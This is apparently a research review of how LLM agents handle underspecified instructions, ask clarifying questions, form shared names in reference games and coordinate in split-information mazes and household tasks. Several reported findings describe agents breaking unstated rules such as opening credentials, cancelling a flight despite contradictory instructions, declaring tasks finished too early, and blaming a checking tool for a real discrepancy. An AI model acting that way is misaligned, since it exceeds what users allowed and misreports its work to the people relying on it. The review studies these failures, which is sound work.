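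On the underspecified versions, agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the frameworks, and in 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw. The framework's effect depended on the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47% of runs in NullClaw and 3% in another framework, OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked in 10.5% of runs in NullClaw and 19.4% in OpenClaw.

| Version of the task | Runs with a request | Success | Estimated success with answers |
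|---|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | – | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Nobody answered the requests in these runs. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a request with the same system's average on the full version. This assumes that one answer supplies all the missing information. The estimates are still far below the success rate with full instructions, because most failed runs contained no request.

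The most worrying results came from tasks whose instructions left out constraints. Agents finished 77.5% of these tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but every finished run broke a rule that had been removed from the instruction. An agent has little reason to ask about a rule that nobody has mentioned, so the lack of compliant runs partly reflects the test's design. A careful worker might still have guessed some of the rules, such as one against opening secret credentials.

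Agents asked more often when a goal or context was missing than when it was ambiguous. Similarly, when Pu and colleagues replaced details with vague phrases like "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption. Deleting the details completely sometimes made the gap easier to notice.

### Penalties for needless questions

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) penalises agents for asking needless questions as well as for failing to ask necessary ones, so that they can't do well by asking about everything. Its 300 coding and database tasks contain 1,131 blockers, which are pieces of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that stop an agent from finishing correctly. A model playing the human answers questions that target a blocker and replies "irrelevant question" to any others.

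The score, Ask-F1, combines precision (P), the share of questions that target a blocker, with recall (R), the share of blockers that the agent resolves:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so it scores 14.5%. An agent that resolved the same four blockers with five questions would score 80%.

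On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% with full information and 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. It resolved 61% of the blockers, and 54% of its questions were on target. GPT-5.4's questions were on target equally often, but it resolved only 23% of the blockers, and its success rate fell from 86.0% to 17.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro found almost as many blockers as Opus 4.6, but only 36% of its questions were on target. On the coding tasks, the four models solved 67% to 85% with full information and less than 10% when they had to ask.

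These drops are larger than one would expect in ordinary work. The researchers kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking, so a guess was nearly always wrong. An agent also had to resolve every blocker in a task, and most tasks had three to five. An agent with an independent 60% chance of finding each of four blockers would find all four only 13% of the time.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 263 pairs of tasks to test whether agents act when they shouldn't or fail to act when they should. Each pair has a sound version and a flawed version that differs in one detail, such as a missing parameter or a record that contradicts another. To pass, an agent must carry out the sound version and either refuse the flawed one or ask about it. Agents that always act or always refuse score zero, and choosing at random scores at most 25%.

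The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost as high. On average, models acted correctly on 80.6% of the sound tasks and held back correctly on 59.1% of the flawed ones. Since a refusal counts as much as a question, these scores don't measure how often the agents asked.

Agents held back on 58.5% of the flawed tasks that would have changed something, such as sending an email, and on 61.8% of those that only called for a report, although by the calculation above they should hold back more when a mistake would do lasting damage. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When the flaw appeared only during the work, the agent had already seen it in a tool's output in 74% of the failures.

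### Early and late questions

An answer is less useful if the agent has already done the work that depended on it. To measure this, Gulati and colleagues turned off the agents' ability to ask and supplied the missing information themselves, at points from 10% to 90% of the way through a run. They used 84 variants from the LHAW collection and more than 6,000 runs.

The effect was clearest for missing goals on MCP-Atlas. Agents succeeded on 80% of these tasks with the full instruction, 78% if they learned the goal at the 10% point, 50% at the 30% point, 39% at the 70% point and 40% if they never learned it. For missing inputs, such as which dataset to use, they succeeded on 46% if they learned the input at the 10% point, 36% at the halfway point and 33% if they never learned it. Learning the input halfway through therefore raised success by only three points, although the researchers conclude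 that input information keeps its value until about then.

On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned the goal at the 90% point succeeded on 71% of tasks, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. This result contradicts another claim in the study's summary, that information supplied after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never having it. On TheAgentCompany, agents failed most tasks even with full instructions, so timing made little visible difference. The samples were also small, and the goal results on MCP-Atlas came from only 18 combinations of task and model.

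In the runs where agents could ask freely, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Sonnet 4.5 at 50%. That seems late for a question about the goal, though an agent often can't see what else is missing until it has started. When Trinh and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 only the task description and a way to ask questions, with no access to the database, the share of blockers it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. It therefore seems best for an agent to settle the goal at the start, read the relevant material, and ask about anything still unclear before making a change that is hard to undo.

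### Questions that the agent could answer itself

Sometimes an agent should check its environment instead of asking the user. If a user tells an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist, and the shopping cart already contains three other things, the agent can discover them by opening the cart. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and examines 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini on each of two benchmarks, AppWorld (everyday apps) and ALFWorld (household tasks in text). In 37% of the AppWorld failures, the agent had never gathered the information it needed, and in another 33% it had the information in its context but acted against it. For ALFWorld, the figures were 27% and 67%.

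The researchers then added a second agent that checked each change before it took effect, looked up missing facts and pointed out any the first agent had overlooked. Together with a prompt to explore first, this raised GPT-5-mini's completion rate on the harder AppWorld tasks from 42.0% to 62.6%, without asking the user anything. Many errors that look like failures to ask may therefore occur because the agent didn't look for the information or didn't use what it had already seen.

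Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, propose that an agent should look up whatever a read-only check can settle and ask the user about the rest. The agent may also act first if it tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. This rule builds on the idea of presupposition from Stalnaker and Lewis. For instance, "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" presupposes that only one reservation fits.

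To test agents against this rule, the researchers wrote 16 requests of this kind and varied what a search revealed about a second matching record. The 36 older models they ran acted without asking in 20% of runs when the search listed both records, 54% when it showed one record and a count of two, and 79% when it showed one record and no sign of another. The last figure is almost the same as the 80% when only one record existed.

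Three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, did much better. Whenever the search gave a count of two, they opened the second record and never went on to act. This is a good reason not to assume that newer models share the failures of older ones. But when nothing pointed to a second record, the newest models acted in 93% to 100% of runs.

Making a model more cautious isn't enough to fix that last problem. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent can read looks the same whether there is one record or two, it must act without asking equally often in both cases. It can avoid the mistake only by asking every time, even when there is only one record. Telling the older models to do only what the user's words authorised had a similar drawback. When the search gave a count of two, they acted 9% of the time, down from 54%, but most of them also acted much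 less often when there was only one record.

### What questions cost the person who answers

Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of asking: it interrupts the user, delays the work and can reduce the user's trust. To test whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would take these into account, they varied a note telling it how available the user was. Over 300 runs, it asked 124 questions when the note described a busy executive, 186 with no note, and 266 when the note said the user was waiting to help. Being able to ask raised its score for partial progress by 16.7, 23.3 and 25.6 points respectively. The 62 extra questions it asked with no note, compared with the busy executive, brought 6.6 more points, but the further 80 it asked when the user was waiting brought only 2.3.

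*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), a study of people and models in a building task, found that people seldom asked about ambiguous wording. They acted on a guess instead, and the confusion sometimes came up again later. Models sometimes asked. Guessing is reasonable when mistakes are easy to fix, as in a building task, so human behaviour there is a poor standard for an agent that can delete files.

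Zheng and colleagues found that clarifying questions can also make people less careful with the answer that follows. People who had answered such questions accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for those who had not. They also accepted more of the sound ones (76% against 61%), perhaps because the questions had led to recommendations that suited them better. That better fit is a weaker explanation for why they accepted errors more often in the parts that a question had covered (60%) than elsewhere (43%).

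### When another agent gives the instruction

A subagent receives its instruction as text, just as these agents did. Nothing in the experiments suggests that it would notice more gaps because a model wrote the text, so subagents probably also tend to act on incomplete instructions. The measured rates do not apply to them, because the rates changed greatly between frameworks and a subagent with no means of asking will never ask. Researchers also chose which details to delete, and an orchestrator may leave out different ones. For example, it might well write "the file" because its own context makes clear which file it means, and vague phrases like this are the ones agents tend to misread confidently.

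A subagent's question to an orchestrator interrupts no one and may take only seconds, so by the calculation above, asking can be worthwhile even when the subagent is fairly sure what the instruction means. Ask-F1 penalizes needless questions heavily because human time is valuable, and that penalty would be too strict here. If the orchestrator has to pass the question on to a person, though, it does take up human time.

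The biggest difference may be that the simulated users had the exact information the researchers had removed, while an orchestrator may not know what the person wanted. Suppose the orchestrator answers by picking the more likely of the two readings, which have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The expected value of acting is still 0.7, or 0.1 if a wrong act is worth −2, so asking has gained nothing. But the subagent now has a definite instruction and no reason to doubt it.

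## Description games: whether partners build a shared way of referring to things

Researchers use description games to study how partners settle on names for the things they work on together. One partner (the director) describes an object or arrangement, and the other (the matcher) has to find or rebuild it. Most of these games follow Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's tangram experiment, in which the descriptions got shorter from trial to trial. The models that play them can usually take images as well as text.

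### What the games measure

Researchers record how many items the matcher gets right, how many words and turns the pair needs, and sometimes how many of those turns are repairs. They also measure how many words a director reuses from the last description of the same item. Psychologists call a pair's temporary agreement on how to see and name something a conceptual pact. The usual signs of one are that the description gets shorter, keeps some of the same words and still picks out the right thing. *From partners to populations* (2021) adds another sign from human games, which is that a pair's names do not necessarily carry over to a new partner. It calls such conventions partner-specific.

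The choice of formula matters when comparing how many words people and models reuse. Suppose a director first says "dark round basket, thick handle" and later just "thick handle". One measure divides the number of shared words by the number of words in the new description, which gives 2/2, or 1. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across the two descriptions, which gives 2/5, or 0.4. An exact repeat scores 1 on both measures, so the Jaccard index gives a higher score to a partner who repeats long descriptions than to one who shortens them.

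### Two studies with opposite results

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) used photographs of baskets, which have no ordinary names to tell them apart. The director saw 12 baskets in a set order and described them one at a time. The matcher saw the same 12 mixed with six others and had to pick them out and put them in the director's order. Each pair did this four times, with the baskets reshuffled, and could exchange unlimited typed messages. There were 32 pairs of people, 18 pairs of GPT-5.2 copies and 39 mixed pairs, 22 of which had a person as the director.

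Human pairs placed 80% of the baskets correctly in the first round and more than 90% in the fourth, using fewer words each round. The GPT-5.2 pairs started at 92.2% and fell to 76.6%. They used about 1,355 words in the first round, roughly three times as many as the human pairs, and 1,384 in the last. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 points per round. When a person directed GPT-5.2, accuracy started lower than in any other pairing and did not improve.

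The transcripts show some of the reasons. In later rounds, GPT-5.2 directors sometimes described the wrong basket or went through the baskets in the wrong order. GPT-5.2 matchers typically repeated the whole description back, while people typed "got it". One human pair referred to a basket as "the one we worked hard on last time", which no one else would have understood. In one exchange between two copies of GPT-5.2, the director described the wrong basket and the matcher still placed the right one, so a correct match doesn't always show that the matcher understood the description.

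In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of models improved greatly at a game in which one partner described tangram figures and the other identified them. The partners swapped roles every turn. After the matcher chose a figure, both saw whether it was right. There were ten figures, and each came up once in each of five blocks.

| Pair | Accuracy | Words per description |
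|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% in the first block, 93% in the last | 20 in the first block, 6 in the last |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% in the first block, 99% by the fourth | 58 in the first block, 56 in the last |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% in the first block, about 70% in the last | About 30 in the last |

The GPT-5 pairs misidentified nearly half the figures at first and almost none by the end, which suggests that their shared training alone does not explain how the copies understood each other. Their descriptions stayed about as long and reused most of the same words, so much of the improvement probably came from the pair's shared record of which description went with which figure. In that practical sense, the copies had built some common ground. Jones and colleagues also found that they reused twice as many words as the human pairs, but measured this with the Jaccard index, which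 exaggerates the difference.

The mixed pairs did badly partly because people and GPT-5 described the figures differently. Human pairs mostly used analogies, such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 pairs relied heavily on geometry and used analogy alone in only 5% of their descriptions. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies and keep its messages short. Its messages to people became about as short as those between people, but the mixed pairs were still less accurate than human pairs. Two copies of GPT-5 given the same prompt were brief and accurate. The researchers suggest that the copies interpret pictures similarly, which would give them a better starting point than a person and a model have.

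If that is right, different models should also have trouble with each other. Zeng and colleagues paired different models in a few of the basket games. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro ended with 50% of the baskets right whichever of them directed. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 ended with 8% right when one directed and 63% when the other did. These results fit the explanation, but they come from only one or two games per arrangement.

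### What the models remembered and what their prompts said

Members of both teams then ran 40 five-round basket games between copies of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 to find out why their results differed (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026, *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*). In half the games, the prompt was based on the first basket study and asked the models to be "concise but informative". In the other half, the prompt was based on the second tangram experiment and told directors to make descriptions "AS SHORT AS POSSIBLE" and to use one or two words in later rounds.

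Accuracy stayed high with both models and both prompts, so the set-up of the first basket study probably caused the decline there. In that study, the models could reread their earlier conversations but could no longer see the pictures from earlier rounds. Each new picture also came with the message "Previous round feedback shows DIFFERENT baskets", although the same 12 baskets came back every time. The follow-up kept the old pictures in the context and instructed the models that the baskets were the same and that they should carry forward useful names. It did not test these changes separately.

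The original study had also switched off GPT-5.2's step-by-step reasoning to keep its replies fast. In a few extra games with reasoning on, the pairs finished with 92% to 100% of the baskets right. One mistake changes a game's score by about eight percentage points, so these games are too few to show whether reasoning prevents the decline. They are still another reason not to assume that the decline is general to the model.

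The follow-up confirmed that the models don't shorten their descriptions much unless told to. With the milder prompt, GPT-5.2 used an average of 1,251 words per round and GPT-5.5 used 710, and both counts fell only modestly over the game. The blunt prompt cut these averages by 63% and 76%. With the blunt prompt, GPT-5.5 arrived at labels such as "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye" and still got 97.5% of the baskets right. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 92.5% in the last round, and some of its labels were probably too short. For example, "dark round basket" could fit several baskets.

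GPT-5.5 used about five words per basket in the first round, before the pair had any history, and about three in the last. Most of the brevity therefore came from the prompt, and the short labels are not evidence that the pair had built up an understanding. The milder prompt was not neutral either. It told the matcher to explain which features it was using and the director to encourage confirmation, so some of the repetition that looks like poor grounding may have come from following those instructions.

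Long descriptions are also less of a problem for models than for people, and the game doesn't reward models for using fewer words. Shortening is good evidence of common ground between people because they want to save effort and can do so only when they trust their partner to understand. Without that pressure, two models could have common ground and still write long descriptions. A better sign for models is that accuracy rises while the descriptions stay much the same, as long as someone checks that a newcomer could not have done as well.

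*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agents succeeded in reference games and aligned their wording, but did not form pacts specific to a partner. The study compared real pairs with "pseudo-dyads", artificial pairs that combine speakers from different conversations. If a speaker's words resemble a stranger's as closely as the real partner's, the resemblance didn't come from their conversation. People shortened their description of an item the second time they mentioned it, while the agents shortened theirs very little. The agents also mentioned each item fewer times than people did, so they had fewer chances to shorten descriptions later.

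For an orchestrator with many subagents, names that any copy can understand may be safer than a private shorthand. The shorthand would save some words, but a new subagent would have to learn it.

### Seeing the partner's work

In the games above, the director learned what the matcher had done mainly from messages or from feedback at the end. A benchmark from Poelitz and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Harvard gives some helpers a view of the worker's board, so they can check the worker's moves during the task. Its four puzzles use the same pieces in different patterns, so that pairs can develop names for the pieces.

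The shared view helped, but pairs of a person and GPT-4.1 did not improve from one puzzle to the next with or without it. Human helpers who could see the board used fewer words as they went on. GPT-4.1 shortened its instructions only when it couldn't see the board. The researchers attribute this shortening to a lack of checking and clarification, so the falling word count doesn't reflect better understanding.

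The partners also shared few names for the pieces, and fewer as the task went on. GPT-4.1 kept repeating phrases such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern", while a person might write "the checkerboard". The clearest shared names were the ID numbers that people picked up from GPT-4.1. The numbers worked well within a puzzle, but people had to remember them or ask for a list. Two agents could avoid this problem if both had the list in their contexts.

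These comparisons rest on ten people for each combination of role and view. The researchers took their expectations about human pairs from earlier studies and ran no human pairs of their own, so some differences may come from typing instead of talking.

### Training models to shorten their descriptions

*Talk Less, Interact Better* (2024) had already found, in repeated games with images, that models did not shorten their descriptions unprompted, although they were nearly as good as people at interpreting a partner's. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) found the same in a game without pictures, where the speaker had to describe an everyday item, such as a dustpan, without using its name. Difficulty in seeing the images therefore can't fully explain the long descriptions.

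Hua and colleagues then trained open models on 2,000 television scripts. They found places where a character first mentions something in full and later uses a shorter phrase. They trained the models to prefer the shorter phrase at the later mention, and the full phrase at the first mention so that the models wouldn't use a shorthand before the partner could understand it. The trained models shortened their messages by up to 26% over a game, even though the scripts contained no such games, and the listener became more accurate.

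In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) got a speaker model to shorten its descriptions over successive rounds without using examples from human conversation. The speaker wrote four descriptions of a picture, and a listener model guessed which picture each one meant. Training then favoured the shortest description that the listener had matched to the right picture over any that was longer or had failed. Nothing in the training explicitly required the speaker to use fewer words than in the previous round. It learned to do so because shorter descriptions were enough once the pair had a history.

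In games with human listeners, the trained speaker's messages became 41% shorter for photographs and 29% shorter for tangrams, while listeners became more accurate and responded faster as the game went on. When the speaker was trained only for success, its messages grew 7% longer over the game, so an agent trained only to complete tasks may have no reason to develop a concise way of talking to its partner. Training only for brevity brought a listener model's accuracy on photographs close to chance, which suggests that an agent trained this way may produce messages its partner can't understand.

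People vary more in these games than you would expect from the averages. Hua and colleagues excluded 35.5% of their human speakers from the comparison because those speakers kept changing their wording, apparently after misreading the instructions. Vaduguru and colleagues also found some speakers who kept giving long, new descriptions, and listeners took longer to respond to them. A model that fails to shorten its descriptions therefore resembles some people in these studies, though not the typical one.

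### PARLEY: what goes wrong between two agents

Word counts and accuracy show whether a pair improves, but not what goes wrong when it doesn't. Hernandez and Wilson (2026), in *PARLEY*, tried to classify the failures in 400 conversations between copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with 100 conversations for each of four tasks. A conversation ended when the pair succeeded or had taken 30 turns. They later ran 50 more conversations per task with extra instructions on how to collaborate.

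| Task | What the agents do | Success | Success with extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangram reference | One describes a sequence of four figures, and the other builds it from a set of eight | 34% | 46% |
| Map task | One sees a map with obstacles, and the other moves by following directions | 55% | 68% |
| Grid coordination | Both see a grid and try to match a target, but one can place only X and the other only O | 73% | 80% |
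| Scene comparison | Each sees a scene with two different objects missing, and they find all four | 80% | 88% |
| All tasks | | 60.5% | 70.5% |

To find the failures, Hernandez and Wilson had GPT-4o read each transcript and list every error in general terms, whether or not the pair had succeeded. This produced 1,621 errors. A program grouped the ones with similar descriptions, and GPT-4o suggested names for the groups, which the researchers then refined:

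- Verification (34.7%): the agents did not check their progress properly, or declared the task finished too early.
- Feedback integration (21.2%): they did not change their approach after the partner or a tool told them something was wrong.
- Grounding (17.4%): their messages were vague, wordy or repetitive.
- Progress tracking (15.1%): they lost track of what they had tried and what remained.
- Spatial reasoning (6.0%): they misjudged directions or obstacles.
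- Visual interpretation (5.6%): they misread the picture.

Two examples illustrate the first two types. In one grid conversation, the checking tool reported one remaining difference, but both agents said the grids matched and blamed the tool. In a tangram conversation, an agent submitted a sequence, learned that two figures were wrong, tried another sequence and then went back to the first. In both conversations, the agents already had the evidence they needed, so asking the partner another question was not the obvious remedy.

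Ignoring feedback was the type of error most closely linked to failure. It appeared in 78.5% of the unsuccessful conversations and 21.5% of the successful ones, and it remained the strongest predictor when the researchers allowed for differences between tasks. But this may be partly because unsuccessful conversations ran longer, which gave agents more chances to ignore feedback. Every unsuccessful conversation lasted 30 turns, while half of the successful grid conversations took four turns or fewer. Verification errors were more common in successful conversations (89.3%) than in unsuccessful ones (70.3%), perhaps because agents that check more often have more chances to check badly.

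The six types are a convenient way to sort these errors, but they aren't evidence that there are six kinds. Hernandez and Wilson set the program to make three groups and then split each in two, so it would have produced six types from almost any data. GPT-4o also judged its own conversations, so it may have missed errors it was prone to make, such as misreading a picture. The paper reports no check of GPT-4o's error lists against human labels.

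It is also hard to say how far the agents fell short of people, or how much of the shortfall came from communication. The human success rates the paper lists, such as 78% to 96% for tangrams, come from studies with different tasks and rules. The paper also had no solo baseline, and a single GPT-4o that could see both the target and the choices might also have confused similar tangrams. Zeng and colleagues dropped GPT-4o while preparing their basket study because the task was too complex for it, so newer models might well make fewer of these errors or different ones.

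The researchers gave both agents extra instructions to treat first interpretations as guesses, describe things by several features, confirm that they understood each other, never resubmit a failed answer, and change strategy after two failures. Success rose on every task, but the increase was statistically significant only for all four tasks combined (p = 0.019). Because the researchers tested the instructions only as a full set, the trial can't show which ones helped, or whether better grounding contributed to the improvement. They also wrote the instructions after studying failures on these same tasks. One instruction, that a tool report of "4/4 wrong" means all four are wrong, is useful for the tangram puzzle but not for most other work.

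## Puzzles in which each agent sees only part of the information

PARLEY had no solo baseline, but some researchers have included one. They take a puzzle that one agent can solve, split the information between two or more agents, let them talk, and compare the group's score with that of one agent that has all the information. The agents share a goal, so none gains by hiding information or breaking an agreement, as a negotiator might.

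When a group does worse than one agent, dividing the task has hurt performance. The cause may be failed grounding, for example when two agents use the same label for different places. It may also be ordinary overhead, since the agents have to pass facts along, take turns and keep track of what they have decided.

### Mazes with half the map missing

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on small mazes. Each maze was a six-by-six grid drawn in text, with walls in about 30% of the cells. Two agents each got a copy with roughly half the cells hidden, and together the copies showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move, could make only one move at a time, and lost if they stepped into a wall. The researchers didn't tell them how to describe the maze or who should lead.

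A pair's score was the share of the shortest route it had covered. This was calculated as (a − b)/a, where a is the number of steps in the shortest route and b is the number of steps from the pair's last valid position to the goal. A pair that stopped two steps short on an eight-step route therefore scored 0.75. GPT-4.1 listed the agreed moves from each transcript. A program then checked the moves under many possible coordinate systems and kept the most favourable reading.

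In the solo baseline, one agent got either the complete map of a maze or both half-maps. Half the models solved nearly every maze when given the complete map. About a third did clearly worse with two half-maps, so combining the halves adds difficulty. Nearly all the models did worse again when they had to work with a copy of themselves and each copy had only one half-map. Davidson and colleagues call this last drop the collaboration gap.

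| Two copies of | Average score | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.85 | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.38 | 5% |

GPT-4.1 mini could solve these mazes alone, but two copies of it typically got less than halfway and almost never reached the goal. GPT-5 did practically as well in pairs as alone, and its few recorded failures were mistakes in reading the transcripts. It also lost very little on ten-by-ten mazes, where the other strong models tested did considerably worse. The gap between solo and paired performance is therefore not inherent in the task. It was often largest in small models trained to imitate bigger ones, such as GPT-5 nano.

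Pairs of Claude Sonnet 4 agents sometimes failed because they kept asking each other to confirm the last move and never proposed the next one. They also sometimes split up to explore separately, which the scoring program couldn't handle, so their score is probably too low.

### One pair of numbers, two places

In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, the agents agreed to walk into a wall that one of them could see. They started in row 1, column 1, and their maps showed different things about the two neighbouring cells:

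| Cell | Agent A's map | Agent B's map |
|---|---|---|
| Right of the start (row 1, column 2) | Open | Hidden |
| Below the start (row 2, column 1) | Hidden | Wall |

The pair should have moved right. Agent A described its map with the row number first, but didn't say so. It correctly listed (1,2) as open and wrongly listed (2,1) as open. Agent B listed its own walls with the column number first, so it recorded the wall below the start as (1,2). B concluded that the way right was blocked and suggested going down, trusting A's report that the cell below was open. A accepted this and wrongly added that B had confirmed on B's own map that the cell was open.

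Neither agent noticed at first that they ordered coordinates differently, because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order. If the goal had been in row 5, column 6, one agent would have written (5,6) and the other (6,5), and the difference might have alerted them.

The agents had another clue: both maps showed the same maze, so a cell could not be open on one and a wall on the other. Agent A saw that (1,2) was open on its map and a wall in B's list, but it decided to count a cell as a wall if either map showed one there. Asking which number was the row would have exposed the problem. As Traum's criticism of verbatim repeats suggests, a paraphrase such as "the cell to the right of the start" would also have helped more than repeating "(1,2)", since both agents already had the same numbers.

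Other pairs did repair their misunderstandings. In one game, Grok 3 mini proposed a move and Gemini 2.5 Flash objected that its own map showed a wall there. Grok 3 mini replied that the map Gemini had shared earlier showed an open path. Gemini checked, admitted it had misread the map, and agreed to the move. Grok 3 mini could catch the error because Gemini's map was already in the conversation. Smaller models such as GPT-4.1 mini often didn't share their maps and asked about one cell at a time, which left them with less to check against.

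### Why the opening message matters

When o3 worked with GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did, and the share of mazes solved fell from 52% to 31%. Grok 3 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.90 when Grok spoke first and 0.76 when Claude did. The order made no difference to the score of o3 and GPT-4.1, which was 0.76 either way.

The transcripts suggest that a reason is that agents imitate the partner who speaks first. In a game with another copy of itself, o3 opened by listing its whole map, stating where its coordinates started, and asking about particular hidden cells. GPT-4.1 mini opened another game by proposing to move right and see what happened. In reply, o3 named a coordinate system but didn't share its map. It agreed to the move and suggested another step to the right. GPT-4.1 mini also imitated o3, adopting its coordinates when o3 used them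 first.

Davidson and colleagues then let o3 write only the first message of a game and had two copies of a weaker model finish it. This substantially raised the scores of both weaker models they tried, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When o3 wrote that message, it had seen only half the maze, so the message could not have included a solution. The benefit shrank the longer the weaker models had been talking before o3 joined.

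However, a good opening both sets up a way of referring to cells and passes on half the map in a tidy form that the weaker model might not have produced. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these contributed. Either way, a developer who can use only a few messages from a strong model should probably use them at the start.

### More turns with the same number of words

Conversation has an advantage over a single long message, because each partner can find out what the other needs. Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026), in *MT-PINGEVAL*, tested whether models use this advantage. They began by defining a game's level of interactivity, which is the number of messages that the players need. Suppose Ann has to give the answer, Bob has information that she lacks, and no message may exceed a fixed length:

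- At level 0, Ann can reach the target score without any help.
- At level 1, one message from Bob is enough. For example, Bob has a picture and Ann has to name the main object in it.
- At level 2, Ann sends a message and Bob replies. For example, Ann has to say whether her picture contains more beads than Bob's, so she asks how many his has.

Higher levels add more messages. If players can solve a game with k messages, they can also solve it with k + 1, so the interesting games at each level are those they can't solve with fewer messages. A game's level also depends on the length limit and the player. With no limit, Bob could describe every detail of his picture in one message, and a strong model can fit more into a short message than a weak one.

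The researchers used five games. In two, one player described a photograph or a tangram and the other picked it out from several. In the other three, the players answered a question about two pictures, found the one person who appeared in both their lists, or worked out which of two chess positions came earlier in the same game.

Each player could write 128 tokens (words or parts of words) in total, split evenly over a game of 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. In a two-turn game, a player describing a photograph could send one message of 128 tokens. In a 16-turn game, the same player could send that message in eight pieces of 16 tokens and ignore the partner's replies. Good players should never do worse with more turns, because they can still do anything that works in two turns and can also respond to each other.

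With more turns, the models seldom did better and often did worse. In both picture-choosing games, the scores of all five models fell as the number of turns rose. On the questions about two pictures, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 61.5% correct with two turns to 58.8% with 16. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, it improved from 53.2% to 59.3%. Extra turns may therefore help partly by giving a model room to reason, rather than by letting it learn from its partner.

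The main problem in the picture-choosing games was that the players stopped too early. With the photographs, Gemini 2.5 Pro used on average fewer than four of the 16 turns it was allowed. By then the describer could have sent only about 32 of its 128 tokens, and the players could not save unused tokens for a later turn. The guesser answered with little evidence, a form of overconfident uptake, although its prompt stated that asking was better than guessing wrongly.

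Scores rose with more turns in the game with two lists of people, but mostly because the players had more guesses. A simple program that proposed a random person at each turn beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro in the 16-turn version. One exchange shows how a true statement can mislead. Bob asked whether Alice knew anyone with the star sign Leo. She said she knew two, one of whom worked at Tesla, and then asked whether Bob knew an Ethan who worked at Tesla. Bob could reasonably assume that Ethan was the Leo she had mentioned at Tesla, but Alice was now asking about somebody else.

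In the chess game, the two Gemini 2.5 models sometimes suggested an answer before committing to it. The suggestions their partners accepted were right 90% of the time for Flash and 95% for Pro. Both figures were above the models' overall scores, so too much agreement was not the main cause of the failures.

Eisenstein and colleagues also made a rough comparison with recordings of people playing a similar photograph game. The people picked the right photograph 86% to 91% of the time, more often than the models, and used about 60 words between them. Their game was harder in that they had to rule out 12 distracting pictures, more than the models did. But they could speak as much as they liked, and one of the photographs always matched, whereas the models sometimes had to recognize that none did. The people were also talking aloud against the clock, which encourages short turns. The comparison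 shows that this task doesn't require long messages, but it doesn't establish how far the models fall short of people.

More recent versions of Gemini Flash showed similar trends. Gemini 3.5 Flash improved at chess when extra turns came with extra tokens, but even with the extra tokens it showed little or no consistent improvement in the picture games.

### Talking about things that neither agent has seen

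A wrong move in a maze soon reveals a misunderstanding, but agents in a house can talk smoothly for much longer while holding different beliefs about what is in it. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, tried to measure those beliefs directly. They used PARTNR, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, and let its two agents message each other. One agent controlled a four-legged robot and the other controlled a humanoid, and only the humanoid could clean, fill or switch on objects. The two started in different rooms, and a program recorded which rooms, furniture and objects each had seen.

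| Claude 3.5 Sonnet in both roles | Tasks completed | Both agents chose the same action on the same object |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 71% | 94% |
| Sending a message takes a turn | 53% | 2% |
| Messages are free | 41% | 22% |

Messaging nearly eliminated duplicated actions, but the agents completed fewer tasks. When sending a message used up a turn, the success rate also fell by 37 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 5 for Mistral Large. Letting Sonnet agents send messages without using a turn did not help, and they began to repeat almost identical status reports.

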